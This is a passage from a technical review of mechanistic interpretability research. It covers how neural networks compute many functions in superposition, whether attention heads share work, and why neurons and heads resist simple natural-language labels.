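The theorem of Hänni and colleagues fixes a maximum number $k$ of features present at once and a permitted error $\varepsilon$. For a large number $n$ of features, a single layer of width on the order of $\log^8 n/\varepsilon^2$ then makes every AND readable to within $\varepsilon$ on every allowed input. This width grows far more slowly than $n^2/2$, but Shi and colleagues calculate that $\log^8 n$ is about 25 billion for a million features, so the theorem is of little use for estimating the width a real layer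 needs. If the input features are themselves in superposition, the neurons have to read them along overlapping directions, and the width in the theorem rises to roughly $\sqrt n/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Requiring every reading to be accurate to within $\varepsilon$ is stricter than the usual test with a linear probe, a classifier trained on a model's activations, which only has to separate inputs with a feature from inputs without it. Hänni and colleagues show that this weaker condition isn't enough for computation. Suppose the inputs are points in a square centred on zero, and the two features are "the first coordinate is positive" and "the second coordinate is positive". For each feature, a straight line perfectly separates the points that have it from those that don't. But points on opposite sides of the line can be arbitrarily close together, and a feed-forward layer's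 output can change only at a limited rate, so no feed-forward layer makes the AND of the two features linearly separable.

Hänni and colleagues prove that even random Gaussian weights and zero biases, like those of a network before training, make all the ANDs readable if the layer is wide enough and the inputs are sparse. The readout for a pair of features adds the activations of the neurons on which the two features have weights of the same sign and subtracts the activations of the rest. This works because, when both features are present, weights of the same sign reinforce each other and produce larger activations on average. This result makes it more plausible that real networks contain something similar, but it also weakens the evidence from probes. A probe that can read "A and B" from a trained model's activations may be detecting a by-product of the model's weights that no later layer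 uses.

### What the functions cost in weights

In the construction above, the readouts select which ANDs to use. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024), the network itself must compute a specified list of $q$ ANDs, in a specified order, and output them in superposition so that the next layer can use them.

Their lower bound comes from counting. If a network can be set up for any such list, its weights must hold enough information to distinguish between all the lists. For example, an ordered list of 10,000 out of the 499,500 pairs takes about 189,000 bits to specify. At 8 bits per weight, nearly every list therefore needs at least about 24,000 weights, which is one square matrix between two layers of about 154 neurons each. In general, the network needs on the order of $q \log q$ bits. With a fixed number of square weight matrices and a fixed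 precision, its width must be at least on the order of $\sqrt{q \log q}$. The bound has the same form if the network may be wrong on a fixed share of a specified set of test inputs, as long as that share is below half.

The number of sparse features that $m$ neurons can store grows exponentially with $m$, but in this setting the neurons can compute at most on the order of $m^2/\log m$ features, which is essentially the number of weights.

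Hänni and colleagues' layer computes about $n^2/2$ ANDs with a width of roughly $\sqrt n$, which seems to beat Adler and Shavit's bound, but according to Shi and colleagues, the two results concern different tasks. The bound applies to an architecture that must be able to handle any list of pairs, and it doesn't rule out a smaller network for one particular function. Computing all pairs is a single fixed task, so the weights need not record which pairs were requested.

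Adler and Shavit also give a construction that nearly reaches their bound, with a width of the order of $\sqrt q \log q$. It assigns each output a random set of neurons, called an output channel. Both inputs of an AND feed into its set, and a bias of −1 keeps those neurons inactive unless both inputs are present. The sets overlap, which causes some false activity. The network averages over each set, encodes the results again and uses a threshold to remove the remaining noise. Inputs that take part in very many ANDs would cause too much overlap, so the construction handles them separately and gives each its own random code, much as Hänni and colleagues do.

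The construction assumes that at most two input features are present at once. Allowing $k$ of them multiplies its size by about $k2^k \log n$. For ten features, this factor is over 10,000 even without the logarithm, and a language model probably has many more than ten features active at a time. Far more features can be active if the layer only has to store them. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, the number of randomly chosen features that can be active grows almost in proportion to the width.

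### Noise over several layers

An error that is harmless in one layer may ruin a computation that runs through twenty. Adler and Shavit avoid this problem by restoring exact values at the end of each block of layers, so any number of blocks can follow one another. Hänni and colleagues accept approximate values but follow each computing layer with an error-correction layer, which reduces the noise in the encoding of the features. Such a network can emulate a deep logical circuit with $n$ gates per layer, at most $k$ of them active, on all but a negligible fraction of inputs. It needs a width of roughly $n^{2/3}k^2$ and twice as many layers as the circuit.

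If real networks correct errors like this, their activation vectors should sit on plateaus, where small changes make little difference to the output. A 2023 experiment found such plateaus in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Hänni and colleagues describe this as weak evidence for error correction.

*Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) extends the idea from logic gates to arbitrary small networks, or circuits, and compresses many of them into one larger network. Only a few circuits can be active on any input. Several neurons in the large network represent each neuron of a circuit, and averaging over them reduces the errors from neurons that other circuits are using. The circuits don't have to use one-dimensional features internally. Their layers also don't have to line up with those of the large network, so a researcher who looks at a single layer might see many unfinished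 computations.

The original calculation of how errors spread through several layers was wrong, and noise would have built up too quickly. Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025), in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, corrected it with a different assignment of neurons. No two circuits share more than one large neuron in representing any given pair of their neurons, and the assignment changes from layer to layer, so that the same circuits don't keep disturbing each other. For a network $m$ neurons wide and circuits $r$ neurons wide, with at most $k$ circuits active, the number that fit is roughly

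$$T_{\max} \approx \frac{m^2}{k^2 r^2},$$

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If $m = 10{,}000$, $r = 10$ and $k = 5$, this gives 40,000 circuits, compared with 1,000 if each had its own neurons. As in Adler and Shavit's bound, the capacity grows with the number of weights ($m^2$ per layer).

The largest errors come from inactive circuits. They have no activations, but their weights are still there. Signals from the active circuits leak into them, pass through their weights and return to the active circuits as noise in the next layer. These errors therefore first appear in the second layer. A toy network with only one layer of neurons, such as the absolute-value model, does not have these errors, so its success is not evidence that training can control them.

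Linsefors and Bushnaq's result also depends on assumptions about the circuits, including that an inactive circuit ignores small disturbances. They argue that one can modify any circuit to do this. When Linsefors coded an example by hand, several details that the calculation had left vague turned out to matter. In a follow-up, *Rotations in Superposition* (2025), each circuit has an "on-indicator" spread over several pairs of large neurons to make it more resistant to noise. Adding more pairs would force some circuits to share more than one neuron, which would undermine the error calculation.

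### Do trained networks compute this way?

All these constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not whether training finds them. Results from toy models are mixed. Adler and Shavit report that in a 2025 study by Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, output channels emerged in small networks trained by ordinary gradient descent. The study identified the channels from the signs of the learned weights in networks trained on ANDs of pairs. However, *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes dense circuits in a toy model of the all-pairs AND problem, unlike the sparse connections in the published constructions.

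Another toy model, called "compressed computation", led to a dispute, which Shi and colleagues recount. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute $\operatorname{ReLU}(f_i)$ for 100 sparse features. An obvious strategy is to give 50 features a neuron each and ignore the rest. The trained network had a lower loss than this strategy achieves, so they concluded that it was computing more nonlinear functions than it had neurons.

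In June 2025, a post entitled *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* disputed this conclusion. Bhagat and colleagues presented the case in detail in 2026. The original network had a residual connection, which carried the features past the neurons, and it encoded them along fixed random directions. Because these directions overlapped, each output also received a little of the other features. Bhagat and colleagues showed that the neurons' task was in effect to produce

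$$y = \operatorname{ReLU}(f) + Mf,$$

where the matrix $M$ comes from the overlaps. The second term is linear, so a network may be able to reduce its loss by fitting part of it, without computing any additional ReLUs.

Their experiments support this explanation. When they set $M$ to zero, the trained network no longer did better than the obvious strategy, even if they started from one already trained with the mixing term. When they varied the amount of mixing, the advantage peaked at an intermediate level. The neurons' input and output directions were also concentrated in the 50-dimensional subspace in which $M$ was strongest. But the curves came from single training runs, and a hand-built solution based on $M$ reproduced their general shape but not the full reduction in loss. It seems fairly clear that the advantage depended on the mixing term, but exactly how the network used it is still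 unexplained.

The loss function also mattered. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection and the mixing term. With squared error, the network again computed half the features and dropped the others. With higher powers of the error, it spread the errors almost evenly over all 100 features. Suppose the network can have errors of 1 and 0 on two features, or 0.8 on both. Squared error favours dropping one feature, because the squares add up to 1 in the first case and 1.28 in the second, while the fourth power favours sharing, because the sums are 1 and 0.82.

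In the network trained on the fourth power of the error, each feature used five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When the researchers moved one feature's pattern of activation to the neurons of another, the strongest output moved to the second feature in every pair they tested. The network therefore computed with shared neurons, although its outputs were on average only about 0.81 times as steep as the true function. This is the best evidence so far that a trained network can compute more functions than it has neurons, using a code like those in the constructions. But the result changes easily, since the same network trained on the more usual squared error did not share its neurons at all.

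These results don't show how much language models compute in superposition, because language models have many layers, unknown features and a different loss function. But the constructions suggest that networks relying heavily on superposition will have few features confined to one or a few neurons, as Hänni and colleagues expect. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis for tracing a model's computations as the units of sparse autoencoders, which researchers train specifically to separate features. That is hard to reconcile with a code that spreads every feature over a hundred neurons, but less so with moderate sharing, like the handful of neurons per feature in Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network.

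## How attention heads share work

Each attention layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, has 32 heads, so it could do only 32 jobs if each head did one. In *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Anthropic researchers suggested that attention layers contain more single-purpose units, which they call attentional features, than heads, and that these units share heads much as features share neurons. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adopts the same hypothesis. But heads differ from neurons in ways that make superposition harder to define and detect.

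### Several jobs without interference

If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, its output points in the same direction for both, so a later layer usually needs other neurons to tell which was present. A head's output can point in as many as $d_{\mathrm{head}}$ independent directions. Suppose its OV circuit is

$$W_{OV} = a\,r_1^\top + b\,r_2^\top,$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are perpendicular, and so are $a$ and $b$. If the head attends to a token with a component along $r_1$, it writes along $a$, and if the token has a component along $r_2$, it writes along $b$. A later layer can read the two outputs separately, without interference and without help from any other head. From this, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, conclude that a head can be polysemantic without superposition.

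They go too far when they also say that a polysemantic neuron needs other neurons to separate its meanings, and that this is superposition by definition. In the earlier example of two features rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron needs the other, but there is no superposition. The help can also come from outside the neurons. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a neuron that responded to three unrelated kinds of token pair, such as "it's" and "many of", while no other neuron was active to separate them. The model distinguished them by combining the neuron's output with the rest of the residual stream. Heads still differ from neurons, because a head can keep its jobs apart in its own output, while a neuron can at most vary the strength of its output.

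Jobs that share a head can still interfere with each other. The head's attention weights from each token sum to one, so two jobs compete if they need to attend to different positions from the same token. When the head attends to a token for one job, its OV circuit also moves any information there that the other job uses. Jobs therefore share a head most easily when they are needed at different tokens.

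It is also unclear whether to count heads or dimensions. In a feed-forward layer, the neurons are both the units and the dimensions of the activations, but an attention layer with 32 heads of 128 dimensions each can write to as many as 4,096 dimensions. If that layer has 33 jobs, it has more jobs than heads but may have thousands of unused dimensions. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* allows for either count when it extends the definition of superposition to attention.

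### Three kinds of sharing

One head may do several jobs. In Claude Haiku 3.5, Luger and colleagues found a head that links the two tokens of a year such as 1776, the pieces of a long word, and successive line breaks.

Several heads may share one job. Luger and colleagues mention a group of heads that together work out where to break a line. They don't count this as superposition, because each head is interpretable on its own.

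Head superposition, in the strict sense, occurs when a layer has more attentional features than heads and at least some of those features depend on combinations of heads that also serve other features. Studying one of these heads alone would be misleading, because its contribution to a feature might make sense only alongside those of other heads. As of May 2026, Luger and colleagues suspected that real models spread attentional features over several heads but had no confirmed example. The clearest cases come from toy models, and researchers have disputed some of those.

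### Rules that begin with the same token

The first toy model used skip-trigrams, which are rules of the form "if A came earlier and the current token is B, predict C". Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) reports on small one-layer transformers trained on random tokens, in which certain skip-trigrams occurred more often than chance. The rules shared the same A but had different B and C, for example:

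- if 0 came earlier and the current token is 1, predict 4;
- if 0 came earlier and the current token is 2, predict 5;
- if 0 came earlier and the current token is 3, predict 6.

The researchers called such rules OV-incoherent. A single head can attend back to 0 from each of the three current tokens, but its OV circuit receives only the 0 as input. The head therefore writes the same vector in all three cases, scaled by the strength of attention, and cannot determine whether the output should be 4, 5 or 6. When there were more of these rules than heads, the trained models encoded each rule across at least two heads.

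A simplified example shows how two heads could follow three rules. When head A attends to token 0, it changes the scores of tokens 4, 5 and 6 by 2, −2 and 1, and when head B attends to token 0, it changes them by −2, 2 and 1. A head that does not attend to token 0 attends to a token for which it writes nothing, so it leaves the scores unchanged. Token 4 therefore gets the largest increase when only A attends to token 0, and token 5 when only B does. When both do, the changes add up to 0, 0 and 2, so token 6 gets the largest increase.

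| Current token | Heads that attend to 0 | Score of 4 | Score of 5 | Score of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| 2 | B | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | A and B | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The correct token has the highest score in every row. Head A on its own seems to predict 4, but without it the model would predict 5 after token 3. The unwanted score of 1 for token 6 in the first two rows is a kind of interference.

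Two months later, Anthropic's researchers found that the task doesn't require this kind of sharing. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) gives an exact solution with two heads, which works for a large number of rules:

1. One head always attends to the current token and raises the score of the matching C, as if 0 had come earlier.
2. The other head attends to 0 if it is present, and then writes nothing. If 0 is absent, it attends to the current token and writes the exact opposite of what the other head writes.

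If 0 came earlier, the first head's prediction is unchanged. If not, the two heads' outputs cancel, leaving all tokens equally likely. The solution needs the same number of heads for thirty rules as for three, although the heads need enough dimensions to tell the current tokens apart. The test for whether 0 came earlier is one operation that serves all the rules, though the researchers had counted each rule as a separate job. After finding this solution, they were no longer certain that the example was best described as head superposition.

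The trained models, however, divided the rules among the heads and separated the two operations less neatly than the exact solution does. The exact solution therefore shows that the task doesn't require heads to be in superposition, but it doesn't explain what the trained models did.

A critic of this line of work argued more broadly that a computation spread over heads in a confusing way may simply be an algorithm that nobody has understood yet. Skip-trigrams may also be the wrong units. Because of the softmax, a head's attention to one token depends on which other tokens are present, and a list of independent rules cannot express this.

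### When the right output depends on two earlier tokens

In reply to the first toy model, two other researchers proposed an "OV-coherent" one. In it, the current token is always the same, but the information to copy from one earlier token depends on another earlier token. The rules have the form "if A and B both came earlier and the current token is 0, predict C".

Each sequence contains two of the signal tokens 1, 2, 3 and 4, or one of them twice, along with irrelevant tokens. That makes ten possible pairs, each with its own correct prediction. A one-layer model with two heads learned the task perfectly. Each head had an order of preference among the signal tokens and attended only to the one it ranked highest among those present:

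- Head A preferred 2, then 3, then 4, then 1.
- Head B preferred 1, then 4, then 3, then 2.

Suppose the sequence contains 3 and 4. Head A attends to 3. It would have attended to 2 if 2 were present, so it supports the pairs (1,3), (3,3) and (3,4). Head B attends to 4, which rules out 1, so it supports (2,4), (3,4) and (4,4). Only (3,4) gets support from both. Each head contributes information about a token it isn't attending to, and because their orders of preference are reversed, together they attend to both signal tokens.

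The heads clearly compute the answer jointly, but not because there are too few of them. The critic pointed out that a single head could solve the task by attending equally to all the signal tokens. Each signal token would add 2 to every pair that combines it with a different token and 3 to the pair in which it appears twice. If tokens 3 and 4 are present, (3,4) gets 4, while (3,3) and (4,4) get 3 each. If token 3 appears twice, (3,3) gets 6 and the other pairs containing 3 get 4. Such a head needs at least four dimensions to keep the signal tokens apart, and the heads in the trained model had five.

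One of the model's designers agreed that interference and distributed computation are not enough to establish superposition. The designer also noted that if each head had only one dimension, two heads could still solve the task, but the single-head solution would no longer work. This looks more like a real shortage, but of dimensions rather than heads.

A single head can also run short of dimensions. The matrix $W_{QK}$ is a sum of at most $d_{\mathrm{head}}$ terms, each matching one direction at the current position with one at an earlier position. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) describes a toy head with five dimensions that had to match between five and ten pairs of features. With five pairs, each had its own term. Additional pairs mostly shared the weakest term, so the head could not distinguish them and sometimes matched features from different pairs.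 The most important pairs still had their own terms. The theory in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) suggests that dividing such pairs among many small heads reduces interference, provided the heads aren't too small.

### Gates that separate the heads

If a layer really does carry more jobs than it has heads, one might recover the jobs by training a larger layer to imitate it. The gated attention block does this for the OV-incoherent rules. It has twice as many heads as the original layer, and each head has an extra gate for every pair of positions:

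$$g^h_{ts} = \operatorname{clamp}\left(q^h_t \cdot k^h_s,\ 0,\ 1\right), \qquad \tilde A^h_{ts} = g^h_{ts}\, A^h_{ts}.$$

The vectors $q^h_t$ and $k^h_s$ are additional learned functions of the residual stream at the two positions. The clamp sets negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1, so a closed gate blocks the head completely. Training minimises the difference between the outputs of the original and the gated layer, plus a penalty on open gates. The penalty uses the 0.6th power of each gate's value, so two half-open gates add more to the penalty than one fully open gate. This discourages several heads from acting on the same pair of positions.

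The designers tested the method on a one-layer model with four heads that had learned five rules. They counted a rule as belonging to one head if the model still predicted the right token after they removed any or all of the other heads. In the original model, four rules each belonged to a single head, while the fifth depended on all four heads. In the gated block, every rule belonged to a single head. The method gave similar results on other toy models, including some with hand-set weights.

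But the penalty rewards a description with one head per rule, and eight heads are more than enough for five rules. The experiment shows that such a description can reproduce the original layer's output, but it doesn't show that the original layer computed it that way. The designers did not work out how their trained models followed the rules, and they did not test the method on a language model. The gates also can't separate a computation whose heads attend to different tokens, as in the OV-coherent model, or one that is spread over several layers.

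### Five attentional features in two heads

Anthropic's 2024 toy model fixes the true attentional features in advance, which avoids disputes about what to count. Each of the five features has its own attention pattern $A^i$ and OV matrix $W^i$, both mostly zeros. The target is the combined output of the five, passed through a ReLU. The model must reproduce it with two heads, using a learned matrix $M$ that mixes the five patterns into two and the five OV matrices into two.

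Writing $m_i$ for the column of $M$ that belongs to feature $i$, one can multiply out the two heads' combined output before the ReLU:

$$\sum_{i,j} (m_i \cdot m_j) \sum_{s \le t} A^i_{ts}\, W^j x_s.$$

The terms with $i = j$ are the signal. The others are interference, where feature $i$'s attention pattern moves feature $j$'s information. The size of the interference depends on the dot product of the two columns, as it does for the feature directions in Elhage and colleagues' toy model.

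After training, the arrangement of the five columns strongly resembled the geometry in that earlier model. The formula makes the resemblance less surprising, because it uses the same matrix to mix both the patterns and the OV matrices, which builds the same kind of dot products into the model. Sparsity mattered here too, since there were usually no signs of superposition when the OV matrices were dense.

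This is head superposition in the full sense, with five known features sharing two heads. But the model is given the attention patterns, while a real head must compute its own with a QK circuit and a softmax. If $M$ contains negative numbers, the mixed patterns can have negative weights, which a softmax never produces. Luger and colleagues, who include two of the toy model's designers, concede that it is unclear whether past toy models capture something that occurs in real heads.

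### Independent factors, shared heads

Evidence from trained language models is indirect. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report that when each replacement feature was tied to a single head, two to four times as many usually had to be active to reach the same error. In a study by He and colleagues, about a quarter of the learned units were spread over several heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports that most components of the query and key weights extend across all heads in a layer. These results suggest that heads work together, but not necessarily because there are too few of them.

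*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, a study presented at ICML in 2026, examines how attention heads share work in transformers whose correct computation is known. The training data come from several independent hidden processes, or factors. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) used five such factors, each of which emits a symbol at every step. Each combination of the five symbols corresponds to one of 432 tokens, so a token's number does not show that the token has five parts.

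To predict the next token, a model must track the state of each factor. Tracking all combinations of states would take 242 dimensions, but tracking each factor separately takes two per factor, or ten in total. During training, the number of dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variation in the activations fell to about ten. Each factor got its own subspace, perpendicular to the others, so the factors are not in superposition in the residual stream.

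One might expect the heads to divide up the factors in the same way. The ICML study found that they need not. Let $P_n$ be the projection onto factor $n$'s subspace. The attention layer's update to that factor is

$$\Delta_n(t) = \sum_h \sum_{s \le t} A^h_{ts}\, P_n W^h_{OV}\, x_s.$$

Accurate predictions require the right total for each factor, but they don't determine how much each head contributes. Suppose there are two factors and two earlier positions. Factor 1 needs 80% of its information from the first position and 20% from the second, and factor 2 needs the reverse. Here are two ways for two heads to provide this:

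| | Head A attends to the two positions | Head B attends to the two positions | Factor 1 uses | Factor 2 uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate heads | 80%, 20% | 20%, 80% | A only | B only |
| Shared heads | 100%, 0% | 0%, 100% | 0.8 A + 0.2 B | 0.2 A + 0.8 B |

The two arrangements give identical results. In the second, each head serves both factors, and neither head's attention pattern matches the pattern either factor requires. The OV circuits supply different proportions for each factor, and can set them independently because the factors occupy separate subspaces.

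This is the problem that the study's measure, effective subspace attention, addresses. It combines the attention patterns with what the OV circuits send to a given subspace. In a simple case where head $h$ multiplies the information for factor $n$ by a number $c^h_n$, such a measure is

$$E^n_{ts} = \sum_h c^h_n\, A^h_{ts}.$$

For factor 1 in the example, this gives 80% and 20% under both arrangements. The individual attention maps differ, but the combined quantity is the same and shows the computation that the theory predicts.

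The trained transformers showed several arrangements. Some heads specialised in one factor, some worked with others on a single factor, and some contributed to several factors. Which arrangement emerged depended on the number of heads, the course of training and the "spectrum" of the hidden process, meaning the eigenvalues of the matrix that describes how its state changes from step to step. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) gives a formula that helps explain the role of the spectrum. It approximates the model's estimate of the hidden state at position $t$ by adding up the evidence from each token:

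$$r_t = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{t} \left(\pi\, T^{|z_s}\, T^{\,t-s} - \pi\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the long-run distribution over hidden states, $\pi T^{|z_s}$ is the estimate after seeing only token $z_s$, and multiplying by $T^{\,t-s}$ carries that estimate forward to the present. An eigenvalue of 0.5 halves a token's influence at every step, so a token three positions back counts for one eighth as much as the current one. Two factors with the same eigenvalue can use the same attention pattern, so one head can serve both. If the eigenvalues differ, the factors need different patterns, which two heads can provide one each or in combination. With a negative eigenvalue, the influence changes sign at every step. Attention weights cannot be negative, so another head has to supply the opposite sign.

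All of this can happen even when a layer has no more jobs than heads, which complicates the search for head superposition in real models. Luger and colleagues hope to find a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but clear when several heads are examined together. The ICML study produced heads of this kind for factors in perpendicular subspaces, so finding them would not by itself show that a layer had fewer heads than jobs. Applying effective subspace attention to a language model would also require knowing the relevant subspaces, which the researchers knew in the synthetic experiments from how they generated the data.

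## Why neurons and attention heads resist naming

To explain a network by its units, a researcher has to know what each unit does, ideally in a phrase as short as "responds to dates". To name a unit, researchers usually run a large amount of text through the model and collect the passages that activate the unit most. A person or a language model then describes what the passages have in common, and researchers test the description on new text. Any of these steps can go wrong when a unit serves several purposes.

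### Writing and scoring a description

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 both to describe neurons and to test the descriptions. In the test, GPT-4 predicted from the description alone how active the neuron would be on each token of a passage. The score was based on the correlation between predicted and actual activations, so a perfect description would score 1 and a useless one about 0.

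OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 feed-forward neurons of GPT-2 XL, and most of the descriptions scored poorly. More than 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had a description that scored at least 0.8, but according to OpenAI's summary, most of these neurons were not very interesting. Some of the low scores were due to GPT-4's limited ability to describe neurons. People wrote better descriptions, and scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description after seeing the neuron's activations on them.

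Scores of this kind can measure different things. Templeton and colleagues had a language model rate, from 0 to 3, how well a description fits the text on which a unit is active. This measures specificity, or whether the described property is present when the unit is active. A unit that is active on only half of all dates could still be perfectly specific to dates, so Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, also checked sensitivity, or whether the unit is active when the property is present.

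Neither measure captures how the unit's output affects the rest of the model. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might make a capital letter more likely to come next, or it might help to count sentences, and the description "full stops" fits both. Telling these apart requires changing the neuron's activation and observing the effect. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang et al., 2023) tested whether neurons were active on all the text their GPT-4 descriptions cover and no other, and whether they had a causal role in how the model handles the concept. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal role.

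### Uses that the strongest examples hide

In the toy network that computed absolute values, many neurons had one feature with a large weight and others with smaller weights. An invented example shows what this does to a description. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to legal citations, which are rare, and weakly to Korean text, which is more common:

| | How common it is | Typical activation | Total activation over a million tokens |
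|---|---|---|---|
| Legal citations | 1 token in 10,000 | 8 | 800 |
| Korean text | 1 token in 100 | 2 | 20,000 |

A neuron whose 100 strongest activations all come from legal citations gets the name "legal citations", even if 96% of its total activation comes from Korean text. Scoring the description may not reveal the mistake. If half of the test tokens come from the strongest examples and the other half are random, the description correctly predicts high activations for the first half and zero for nearly all of the second. Only about one random token in a hundred is Korean, and the neuron's activation of 2 on those tokens is a small error, so the correlation between predicted and actual activations stays close to 1.

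Bills and colleagues tested their descriptions on a mixture of strongly activating and random passages. For a unit that is rarely active, Bricken and colleagues argue, this mostly tests whether a description can separate large activations from zero. They took half of their test passages from across the unit's whole range of activation. They also had a person rate units in the same way, without knowing which were neurons and which were features extracted with a sparse autoencoder (a wide network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active units at a time). The model was a one-layer transformer with 512 feed-forward neurons. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, and they considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The rater was one of the researchers, but automated scoring also favoured the features.

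One of these features was active mainly on Hebrew text and made Hebrew characters more likely to come next. No neuron corresponded to it, and the closest match had a correlation of only 0.1. None of the layer's 512 neurons had Hebrew letters among the examples that activated it most strongly, so someone who named every neuron from those examples would have concluded that the layer did nothing specific to Hebrew. The feature is unlikely to be an accident of one training run, because a second transformer, trained from a different random start, had a feature whose activations correlated with it at 0.92.

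The neuron that best matched the Hebrew feature was also the best match for a feature for Arabic script, and it responded to a mixture of non-English languages. This is expected under superposition, since different languages rarely occur together. The direction of the Arabic feature had sizeable weights on 27 neurons, and the three largest were all negative. Bricken and colleagues chose these scripts partly because a computer can recognise them easily. It would be much harder to show that no neuron corresponds to a feature such as "text about fantasy games".

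Weak activations are harder to interpret for extracted features too. When the Arabic feature's activation was above 5, 98% of the tokens were in Arabic script, but when it was barely active, only 25% were. The activations on other tokens might be interference, or the extracted direction might be slightly off.

### Descriptions that depend on the text

The choice of text can be as misleading as the choice of examples. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes "neuron 221" in BERT, an earlier language model from Google. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that gave the neuron its highest values asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with a date and described historical events. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. A researcher with only one of these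 collections would have found a convincing name for the neuron, but the name would have depended on the collection.

Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron or other direction in activation space, or sentences chosen at random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for BERT's neurons but in only 14% of the sets chosen at random. Across four text collections, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. Patterns were just as common for random directions, appearing in 82% of the sets.

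Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences are close together, so the sentences furthest in any given direction tend to be neighbours and have something in common. Each text collection also occupies its own region of the space, so the same direction leads to a different neighbourhood in each. The annotators were often describing the neighbourhood rather than the direction. A few directions seemed to have a more general meaning. For about 2% of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more or less common along the neuron's direction in all four collections. A list of ten top sentences doesn't show which directions these are.

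The "neurons" in this study were the 768 coordinates of BERT's final output for each sentence, not the hidden units of a feed-forward layer. These coordinates belong to the residual stream, which has no special basis, so it isn't surprising that they were no more meaningful than random directions. Feed-forward neurons might do somewhat better in the same experiment. But people also name them using particular collections of text, and a description that scores well on one collection needs testing on others.

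### Several descriptions for one unit

If a neuron has several uses, the obvious remedy is to let it have several descriptions. PRISM, a method from Kopf and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, works as follows:

1. Take 1,000 text excerpts spread evenly over the top 1% of the unit's activations, instead of only the very strongest.
2. Turn each excerpt into a vector that represents its meaning, and sort the vectors into five clusters.
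3. Show a language model the 20 strongest excerpts in each cluster, with the most active tokens marked, and have it write one description per cluster.

PRISM also measures how polysemantic a unit is by comparing its five descriptions with one another. If they are similar, the unit probably has one use, and if they differ widely, it has several. One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI had labelled "possibly monosemantic", received descriptions ranging from quantities and time periods to personal experiences and indefinite articles.

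To score a description, Kopf and colleagues generated text that fit it and measured how often that text activated the unit more strongly than ordinary text did. A useless description would score 0.5 on average.

| Units | Best of five descriptions | Average of the five | Single description from an earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
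| GPT-2 Small, autoencoder features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2, autoencoder features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The first column overstates PRISM's advantage, because the best of five attempts will usually beat a single attempt even if the descriptions are no better. When Kopf and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL neurons descriptions written for other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65. The best of PRISM's own five scored 0.85, which shows that at least one description often captures something real. But if a neuron had five uses and PRISM had found them all, every description should score well. Instead, the average was about the same as for the earlier method's single description.

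The clustering may also produce several descriptions for a single use, because it groups excerpts by topic. A neuron that responds to the word "a" in recipes and in contracts could get a cluster for each. The top 1% is a wider selection than usual, but it leaves out the weaker activations in which features like the Hebrew one were hidden. To check the polysemanticity measure, one of the researchers described and rated six units by hand. These ratings agreed well with the automatic ones, but six units are too few to show that the measure is reliable.

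### Four attention heads

Attention heads are harder to describe than neurons. A head connects two positions, so a description must cover both where it attends and what it copies. A head can also perform several separate functions. Luger and colleagues at Anthropic built HeadVis, a tool that shows how a head behaves across a wide range of text, and in May 2026 they published studies of four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5.

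HeadVis can break the score for a pair of positions down by feature. If the residual stream is approximately a sum of feature directions $w_i$ with values $f_i$, then the score from position $t$ to position $s$, before scaling, is

$$x_t^\top W_{QK}\, x_s \approx \sum_{i,j} f_i(t)\, f_j(s)\; w_i^\top W_{QK}\, w_j.$$

Each term in the sum that gives the attention score pairs a feature at the current position with one at the earlier position, and the largest terms suggest why the head attends there. A similar sum shows which features the OV circuit reads and writes. The features come from a learned dictionary of 10 million, so an explanation of a head can be no more accurate than the names of the features in it.

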